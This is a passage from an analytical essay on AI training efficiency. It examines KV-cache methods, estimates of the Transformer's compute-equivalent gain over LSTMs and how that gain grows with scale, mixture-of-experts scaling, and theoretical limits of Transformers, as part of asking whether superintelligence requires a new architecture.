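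### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced in its V2 model and kept in V3. MLA stores a compressed summary of each token, from which every head can reconstruct its own keys and values. In slightly simplified notation, the equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) are

$$c_t=W^{D}x_t,\qquad k_{t,i}=[\,W^{K}_i c_t\,;\,r_t\,],\qquad v_{t,i}=W^{V}_i c_t$$

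Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, and $c_t$ is a much shorter list of numbers. The learned tables $W^K_i$ and $W^V_i$ turn $c_t$ into the key and value for head $i$. The extra piece $r_t$ encodes the token's position, and all heads share it. The model has to cache only $c_t$ and $r_t$.

Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 70,272 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 516,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses GQA. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and stores each number in two bytes, so each layer holds 576 numbers per token. Eight ordinary key-value heads with a dimension of 128 would need 2,048 numbers. The cache for a text of 32,768 tokens takes up about 2.1 GiB in DeepSeek-V3.

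The sources disagree somewhat on how GQA and MLA affect quality. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) rates GQA below multi-head attention and MLA above it, while DeepSeek's report on V3 claims only that MLA is comparable to multi-head attention. Raschka considers GQA comparable too, citing experiments by Ainslie and colleagues and by Meta. The differences are small, and developers still use both methods. Raschka notes that the Indian company Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model. He writes that MLA can perform better with a cache of the same size, but that GQA remains appealing because it is robust, is easier to implement and train, and has fewer settings to tune.

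### Does GQA make training more efficient?

In *LLM-e Guess*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such changes to find out how far language models could still improve if the world stopped making new chips. They sorted innovations by whether the compute-equivalent gain depends on scale, and counted an innovation as scale-dependent if it brings little or no benefit with a small amount of compute but a large benefit with more. They left out techniques that mainly let developers use more chips at once, such as splitting a model across machines, and everything that improves a model only after training.

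They first estimated each gain from published results by comparing active parameters multiplied by training steps. For rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, they compared a model with 110 million parameters to a similarly good one with 65 million and got a gain of 1.7. For layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, they used an older experiment in which an LSTM needed 60% of the usual training steps. For multi-query attention, they used Shazeer's training times and estimated a gain of about 1, where 1 means no improvement.

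They then used a program called nanoGPT to train two small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain was the number of steps the baseline needed to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target. The 0.673 for multi-query attention in the smaller model therefore means that the baseline needed about two thirds as many steps as the multi-query model to reach the same loss.

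| Innovation | Classification | Estimate from published results | Run with 50 million parameters | Run with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Scale-dependent | 20–50 | | |
| Mixture of experts | Scale-dependent | 7–11 | | |
| Sparse attention | Scale-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| Multi-query attention | Scale-dependent | 1 | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Scale-independent | 1.7 | 1.870 | 1.350 |
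| Layer normalisation | Scale-independent | 1.67 | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| FlashAttention | Scale-independent | 1 | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| The last three together | | | 3.483 | 1.800 |

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in chunks that fit into a chip's fastest memory. It leaves the number of steps unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, so counting steps can miss real savings in chip time.

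Foley and colleagues take the results as confirmation of their framework, because the two scale-dependent methods did badly in the smaller model and almost matched the baseline in the larger one. If they are right, the biggest gains tend to need a lot of compute before they become visible, and a successor to the Transformer might look unpromising in small-scale tests. But the experiments are weak evidence for this. The two models differ only by a factor of about two in size and in training compute, and both are tiny by current standards. The results for the scale-dependent methods rise towards 1 but never exceed it, so the runs don't show a gain at either scale. Foley and colleagues also tested only two such methods, neither of which was the Transformer or mixture of experts, the methods with the largest estimated gains.

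The other rows are also a problem. A scale-independent gain should stay about the same, but the combined gain of the last three methods fell from 3.48 to 1.80. Part of the reason may be that the team couldn't train the models to the end, which would have taken about 600,000 steps for a full-sized GPT-2. The figures for the larger model also seem to contain an error. Multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535, lower than the baseline's 3.542, so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1, not 0.931. Sparse attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.418 and a reported gain of 0.964.

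The estimates from published results are also rough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the gain from mixture of experts at two or three, far less than the 7 to 11 in the table.

The classification of multi-query attention mixes up training and inference. Foley and colleagues call it scale-dependent largely because its savings at inference matter more for larger models and longer texts. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, also uses it as an example of a method that helps little at small scale, while giving its training gain as 1. But Shazeer measured a twelvefold speed-up in a model with 211 million parameters, so the benefit was already there at small scale, and anyone could have predicted it for larger models from the formula for the cache. These studies do support the simpler conclusion that sharing keys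 and values has little effect on how much computation a model needs to learn.

### What this means for the installed chips

The first section imagined a world whose chips fall short of the computation for superintelligence by a factor of 20. If that shortfall is in training, GQA leaves it at about 20, and the system still could not be trained. If the chips are sufficient for training but could run only 1,000 copies of the finished system, and the KV cache is what limits the number, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size could raise the number to around 8,000. Those 8,000 copies could do far more research than 1,000.

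Shrinking the cache also stops helping once arithmetic limits the server's speed. Even if the caches in the example took no memory and no time to read, the server would still have to do about 140 billion FLOP per token for the parameters (two for each) and another 86 billion for attention over 32,768 earlier tokens. GQA doesn't reduce the attention arithmetic, since all 64 heads still make their own comparisons. In that case, eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could write about 14,000 tokens per second, roughly seven times as many as with GQA. To go faster, developers would need to cut the arithmetic itself, for instance with sparse attention or a smaller model.

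Serving and training overlap more for reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a huge number of attempts at problems one token at a time, just as it does for a user, so a smaller cache saves chip time even if the number of FLOP stays the same. Shazeer's training times don't capture this, because his models learned from existing translations. Reasoning models also do better when they can write more before answering, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so reducing the chip time needed for long outputs can make a model somewhat more capable even after it has finished training.

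Long texts matter for similar reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts multi-query attention, GQA and MLA in a separate category of innovations that made long inputs practical. It describes them as probably very important but does not quantify their importance. A model that can read an entire codebase can do work that a model limited to a few pages at a time cannot. A compute-equivalent gain measured on short texts would not capture any of this benefit.

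Most of this gain is already in use, though. Current open models have GQA, MLA or something more aggressive, and estimates of how many copies today's chips can run usually start from what these models cost to serve. Multiplying such an estimate by eight for GQA would count the saving twice. Going from GQA to MLA might still help, since DeepSeek-V3's cache per token is less than a quarter the size of Qwen-2.5 72B's, but a developer who already uses MLA has less left to save.

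## How large the Transformer's gain was and why it grew with scale

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers greatly reduced the compute needed for training, whereas grouped-query attention barely changed it. Altman used the switch to Transformers as his benchmark for the architecture he expects. Estimates of the reduction range from about 7-fold to more than 300-fold. Much of that spread comes from measuring the gain at different amounts of compute.

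### The gain as a function of compute

We can track the compute-equivalent gain across scales by writing it as a function $f$ of compute, where the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old method with compute $C$.

The power law given earlier describes the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove. Let that loss be $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives

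$$a\,C^{-\alpha}=b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

Since $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the exponent $1-\alpha/\beta$ is positive and the gain grows with compute. The formula gets simpler with $C_\times$, the compute at which the two curves cross:

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{C}{C_\times}\right)^{1-\alpha/\beta}$$

Below $C_\times$ the gain is less than 1, so a researcher who tested the new method only on very small models would reject it.

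In these formulas $C$ is the old method's compute. But a developer with a fixed budget usually wants to know how many times that budget the old method would need to match the new method's performance. That multiple is $(C/C_\times)^{\beta/\alpha-1}$, where $C$ is now the new method's compute, and it grows faster than the gain in the earlier formulas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves to small language models. For LSTMs they got $\alpha=0.067$ and $a=39.7$, and for Transformers of the early kind $\beta=0.089$ and $b=74.9$. The curves cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, and $1-\alpha/\beta$ is 0.247. An LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP is therefore about 30,000 times past the crossing, and 30,000^0.247 is roughly 13, so a Transformer could match it with a thirteenth of the compute. Doing the same for other budgets gives:

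| Compute | Gain if this is the LSTM's compute | Gain if this is the Transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 4 | 6 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 13 | 29 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 230 | 1,400 |

The last row is the budget that Gundlach and colleagues assign to a notable model of 2023. In that row the two columns differ by a factor of six, even though they describe the same two curves. The paper's formal definition uses the old method's compute, but the published totals fit the right-hand column.

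### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had earlier tried to measure all progress in training methods at once. They collected the results of 231 language models on standard test texts and fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every training token counts for more each year:

$$L=\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha_D}},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{g_Nt},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{g_Dt}$$

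Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the time in years. Training compute is about $6ND$, so "effective compute" grows at the rate $g_N+g_D$ even if physical compute stays fixed. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, that adds up to a factor of around 22,000, while the compute developers actually used rose about a millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the 22,000 figure as progress since 2012.

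The halving time is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the version Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. If the halving time were 22 months, nine years of progress would amount to only about a 30-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2 for the Transformer alone, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is far below the figures in the table, mostly because their formula multiplies a Transformer's loss by a constant and uses the same exponents as for older architectures. That almost rules out a gain that grows with scale, and their estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25.

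They knew this was a weak point and warned that recent innovations might help much smaller models little or not at all, and that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. They also noted that no comparison in their data showed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one.

### Looking for the 22,000 in experiments

To separate these savings, Gundlach and colleagues replaced single components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, reduced compute by a factor of 1.67. Rotary position embeddings reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation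 function in the feed-forward networks by 1.17. Different schedules for how fast the model learns changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains together, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, gives a prediction that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold reduction. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain only 1.33-fold. They attribute the gap to developers choosing components that suit each other. Removing one leaves the rest badly matched, so the model loses more than that component had added to a complete older design. Adding up published gains from separate papers, as forecasters often do, has the same problem.

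This comparison used a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Even with generous allowances from the literature for mixture of experts (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times), the total is about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain by training LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The exponent relating reducible loss to compute was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for early Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. Loss therefore fell much faster with added compute in Transformers than in LSTMs, and changes since 2017 made little difference to that rate. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By extending the curves, they estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets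 and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

They compare the 77 with a figure of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, which seems to be a misreading. Ho and colleagues mention a 61-fold gain, but it comes from an older comparison of translation systems by other researchers.

The 352 applies to Transformers trained according to a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, often called Kaplan scaling after the lead author. It told developers to put most of any additional compute into a bigger model and much less into more text: parameters should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and tokens as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022 a paper about a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow about equally. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction is worth almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, which may be why nobody noticed the mistake earlier, but it saves a factor of 3.7 at the budgets of 2023.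 Their full account for that year is:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Only one of them is a change of architecture. The other corrected an error, so developers can't get the same gain again.

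The total, 3,360, is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The real gap is probably wider, since the 3,360 covers eleven years and the 22,000 covers about nine and a half. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, eleven years would give roughly 90,000.

### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, statistics can show continuing algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then trained a bigger model every year, changing nothing else. Each new model would save more compute than the last, compared with an LSTM of equal performance, and a researcher plotting those savings would see steady algorithmic progress.

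Gundlach and colleagues calculated this for modern Transformers with mixture of experts. Training budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and at that pace the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Under the paper's assumption about mixture of experts, the same models have a constant twofold gain over ordinary dense Transformers, so their progress by that measure is zero. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with dense Transformers is useful to someone who already has a Transformer.

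*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this to explain most of the eight-month halving time. On this reading, the trend that Ho and colleagues found is largely the growing benefit of one change, the switch to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018. If so, extending the trend assumes either that training budgets keep rising or that somebody finds another change of the same kind.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

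The scaling runs used tiny models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Training the largest LSTM on 40 tokens per parameter took about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold gain depends on some extrapolation, because the published fit implies that an LSTM would need several times 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss.

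A small error in the LSTM's exponent changes the result enormously when the curve is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, and the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less sensible because it also changes the losses they had measured. The statistical error of the fit is tiny, but it captures little of the real uncertainty. Most of that comes from not knowing whether LSTMs would have a steeper curve if they were tuned as carefully as Transformers have been, since very few researchers have tried to scale them up.

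These runs also have a bias in the other direction, because all the models read only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers are probably at their best with long texts, as Ho and colleagues point out, so longer texts might have shown a larger gain.

The figures for the small improvements are uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents of early and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as practically the same. But by their own fits, that difference would make the changes since 2017 worth a factor of about 2 at 2023 budgets, instead of 1.33. This doesn't undermine the main result, but "scale-independent" here means only that any dependence on scale was too small to matter in small models.

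In a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, one of the people behind the 22,000 estimate calls the extrapolation heroic but still gives the argument considerable weight. He or she is just as critical of the older estimate, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The author's best guess for overall progress, including work after pre-training, is ten times a year. That would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two networks don't look different enough to account for such a gain. The post gives better data and gains that grow with scale as possible explanations.

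### The part that came from data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, a gap that experiments from September 2026 partly fill. The researchers took one openly published Transformer recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and the web pages used to imitate its training data. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different texts, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

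At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give a 44-fold gain, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave about 15-fold, or a factor of 1.57 a year. As with the ablations, the separate gains combined to less than expected.

These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because every recipe is a Transformer and the experiment therefore doesn't measure the largest change. The other changes to the model had modest effects in both studies. In this experiment, data mattered more than all of them, but it isn't clear that this holds for large models. Small networks have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent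 Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that filtering the data helps at small training budgets and hurts at large enough ones. The 12.0 figure for data could therefore shrink at the frontier, whereas the Transformer's gain grew with scale.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from published figures. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, amount to a combined factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year. Its most concrete check is nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and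 better data for 8. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show only that this explanation is possible.

The same post casts doubt on a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that innovations were making training about four times more efficient each year. Part of that may be double counting. If a company adds chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who bring it back to 60% have made a real 1.5-fold gain. But an outsider who already assumes 60% utilisation for the new chips would count that gain twice.

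A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. One example was Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2 times by itself. A member of the team replied that their paper stops in 2023 because the estimate they were trying to explain stops there. That is a fair reason for the cutoff, but it leaves open how much the last three years have added. The post's author also admits having no experience training language models, and Amodei can see results that outsiders can't.

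### Mixture of experts may also gain with scale

The factor of 2 for mixture of experts is the least certain estimate among the incremental improvements. Gundlach and colleagues took it from the literature, and several studies that examined the gain directly found a larger one.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They varied the size of the experts, which earlier designs had kept the same as that of an ordinary feed-forward network, and found that using more, smaller experts usually works better. By their fitted law, a well-chosen mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, the dense Transformer would need more than 40 times as much.

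An earlier study had instead found that the advantage shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the study's use of 130 billion training tokens for every model, regardless of size. That left the larger models with too little text to learn from, and mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones to do well.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and also found a gain that rises with compute. Their scaling law predicts a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. Theirs is the strongest evidence on this point because they then tested the prediction. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that had trained on the same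 trillion tokens using more than seven times the compute.

Estimates of the gain still differ. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, which is a gain of 1.7. Krajewski and colleagues' figure at about the same budget is 20, and Foley and colleagues' estimate of 7 to 11 lies in between. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) takes a theoretical approach and identifies cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent.

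If the right figure for 2023 were 7 instead of 2, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, closing about half of the gap to 22,000. It would also mean that modifying the Transformer without changing attention can produce a gain that grows with scale. But that gain grows slowly, only doubling between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP in the law of Krajewski and colleagues. The fitted curves for early Transformers and LSTMs imply that the Transformer's gain rises more than fortyfold over the same increase in compute.

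### Does this make future progress slower or faster?

Forethought, a research organisation, examines what this implies if compute stops growing. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave a somewhat larger gain for the Transformer (91-fold at 2017 budgets instead of 77-fold). In that version, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with rising budgets, but only 155-fold with the budget held at 10^18 FLOP. Fixing the budget therefore lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, and without it the doubling time would be much longer.

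The obvious conclusion is that future progress at constant compute should be slower than people expected, because past progress was slower than they thought. On this reading, the well-known eight-month halving time is the wrong number to extrapolate when estimating how much more a fixed stock of chips could do.

Forethought also makes a case for the opposite. If each level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, earlier researchers couldn't have found the methods that work at today's budgets, and results from smaller budgets are little evidence of how many there are. A method whose gain grows with compute also becomes easier to recognise as budgets rise. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by so much that careful tuning of the LSTM couldn't hide the difference.

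Unlike the pessimistic reading, which is based on measurements, the optimistic one relies mostly on the lack of them. It is still somewhat persuasive, because today's developers can test ideas at scales that nobody had in 2017. It would be more persuasive if reinforcement learning, the source of most recent gains in reasoning, also turned out to depend on scale. Forethought thinks this is likely, since a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

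### One large change against many small ones

The Transformer reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by more than all the incremental changes combined. At 2023 budgets, it reduced compute by a factor of 352, while the incremental changes together gave a factor of 2.6, or nearly 10 with the Chinchilla correction. Assuming larger gains of 7 for mixture of experts and 2 for the other changes since 2017 raises the incremental total to about 50. The Transformer's gain would still be larger, unless its advantage in the exponent is a quarter smaller than measured, in which case its gain would also be about 50. At 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer's gain still exceeds that of the incremental changes, but it is only about 6.

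The comparison changes if we measure what a model can do per dollar. GPT-2 and nanochat are both Transformers, yet the cost of a given level of ability fell by a factor of 600 between them, and perhaps a factor of 100 of that did not come from cheaper hardware. The 352 figure also excludes savings in running a model, such as those from grouped-query attention.

Altman's bet on a gain as big as the Transformer's over the LSTM therefore doesn't correspond to a single number. A successor with the same advantage in its exponent could bring a much larger or smaller gain, depending on where its curve crosses the Transformer's. At 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the gain would be about 90 if the curves crossed at 10^20 FLOP, and less than 5 if they crossed at 10^24.

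## Whether superintelligence requires an architecture beyond the Transformer

Some people who expect a successor to the Transformer think it would be useful. Others think nobody can build superintelligence without one. If they are right, existing methods cannot get there first, and the second of the five conditions holds automatically. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformers have limits that will last as long as the architecture does.
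2. Superintelligence needs something that those limits exclude.
3. More scale, better training and outside tools cannot supply it.
4. So superintelligence needs a new architecture.

The argument works only if all three premises concern the same limit. Most of the mathematically proven limits have known workarounds. Slow learning looks more serious, but it may come from how developers train the models.

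If today's models lack something needed for superintelligence, a change other than a new architecture could supply it. "A few more breakthroughs" could mean new architectures, new training methods, or something outside the network, such as a better memory system. A new training method changes how the parameters get their values and can leave the architecture unchanged, as the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models did.

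### Proofs about the cost of attention

The time needed to compute full attention grows with the square of the text's length. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can avoid this if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH concerns logic puzzles with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most $k$ of them. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm can solve these puzzles in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Roughly, when each condition can involve enough variables, no algorithm is much faster than trying every combination. SETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

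The puzzles are connected to attention by a simpler problem, which is to decide whether two collections of $n$ lists of zeros and ones contain a pair, one list from each, whose dot product is zero. If SETH holds, no algorithm can solve this in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$, even when the lists are quite short. Attention takes the dot product of queries and keys, so anyone with a much faster method for attention could enter the lists as queries and keys and read the answer from the output. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) uses this problem, among others, to derive bounds for approximate attention.

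Dubach overstates the case when he counts attention's quadratic running time among the theorems that prove a ceiling for the Transformer. The bound depends on SETH and applies to the worst possible inputs, and the 2022 paper shows that attention takes only linear time if a polynomial replaces the exponential, as in the simplest linear attention. The bound also concerns the computing resources a Transformer needs rather than what it can ultimately do. In Dubach's example, a model with 70 billion parameters needs a KV cache of about 320 GB for a million tokens. That is half the memory of a server with eight H100s, which is expensive but possible today.

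If SETH is true, it also limits every other algorithm, so a successor that took much less than quadratic time couldn't solve the list problem either. Dubach cites Alman and Yu's result that no subquadratic alternative to attention can do some tasks, and reasonably takes it as a reason to expect hybrids instead of clean replacements. Changing the architecture wouldn't remove the computation that these tasks themselves require.

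Two more of the theorems he cites would also apply to a successor to the Transformer, because neither depends on attention. Kalai and Vempala show that a calibrated language model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must make up facts at a certain rate. The other theorem shows that no computable language model can be right about every possible question.

### Serial steps

A Transformer with 50 layers goes through 50 successive stages for each new token, however hard the problem is. Some calculations need more. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some huge fixed number, and repeating this with each new remainder 1,000 times. There is no known shortcut to the last result without the prime factors of the divisor. A network that has to answer immediately therefore seems to have too few stages.

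*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about this limit. It compares Transformers with circuits whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a Transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Theorists believe that many problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time lie outside TC⁰, but they haven't proved it.

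*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites newer bounds that apply to Transformers with several layers and don't rely on any unproven conjecture. It also cites the practical example of Codex, a 2021 OpenAI coding model, which became two to three times less likely to succeed with each operation added to a chain of text manipulations. If each added operation halved the chance of success, ten more would make success about 1,000 times less likely.

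Some long chains of steps can be computed in far fewer stages. For example, a network can find the combined effect of 1,000 card shuffles in about ten stages by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. No similar shortcut is known for repeated squaring.

The limit applies to one pass, and reasoning models make thousands. In a chain of thought, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

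| Intermediate tokens | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | All that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly those that take polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Some of these proofs assume an idealised attention that averages over only the highest-scoring tokens. They have the model imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step the model writes down what the machine does. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the model adds up the head's earlier movements to get its position, then uses attention, which is good at this kind of retrieval, to look up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there.

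*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps adds little and a linear number adds considerably more. In experiments reported in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially for models with few layers.

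The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, so they don't prove that a trained model will reason well. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the relation between the theory and real trained models a central challenge for the field. Writing out every step is slow, but looped Transformers can add serial steps without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. A looped Transformer is still a Transformer, so the limit on serial steps is no reason to think a new architecture is necessary.

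A successor to the Transformer might well also be limited to few serial steps per pass. The LSTM could not be trained in parallel because it took a serial step for every token, so a design that keeps the Transformer's parallel training probably has to accept this limit.

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that long answers are a problem because errors accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of introducing an error, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often detect mistakes and backtrack, and they can run code to check a result. This weakens the argument considerably, although a model still can't correct a mistake it doesn't detect.

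### Learning during use

People get better at a new job over months of doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out for one user is lost when the conversation ends unless some software saves it as notes. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, puts learning on the job at the centre of his idea of superintelligence. On his view, a system that can't do this is not a superintelligence, however much it already knows. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first but is eager to learn any profession.

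Attention does not require fixed parameters, so a company could keep training a Transformer while people use it. But new training can damage old skills, and one user's corrections provide far less data than these models usually need. Separate parameters for every user would also take up a lot of memory. The server from the GQA example could hold 46 conversations because they shared one copy of the parameters. With a full 140 GB copy for each user, it could hold at most four users. Small add-on sets of parameters would need less memory.

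A model can also learn in context, from instructions, examples and its own earlier attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes this as already far more data-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, though with large weaknesses. According to the paper, in-context learning would probably have to store something richer than words to match how humans learn on the job. That might require changes to the network, but it is unclear whether they would amount to a new architecture.

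### The amount of data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps scale could close the gap. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law to show that it can't. In that law, the reducible loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

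$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

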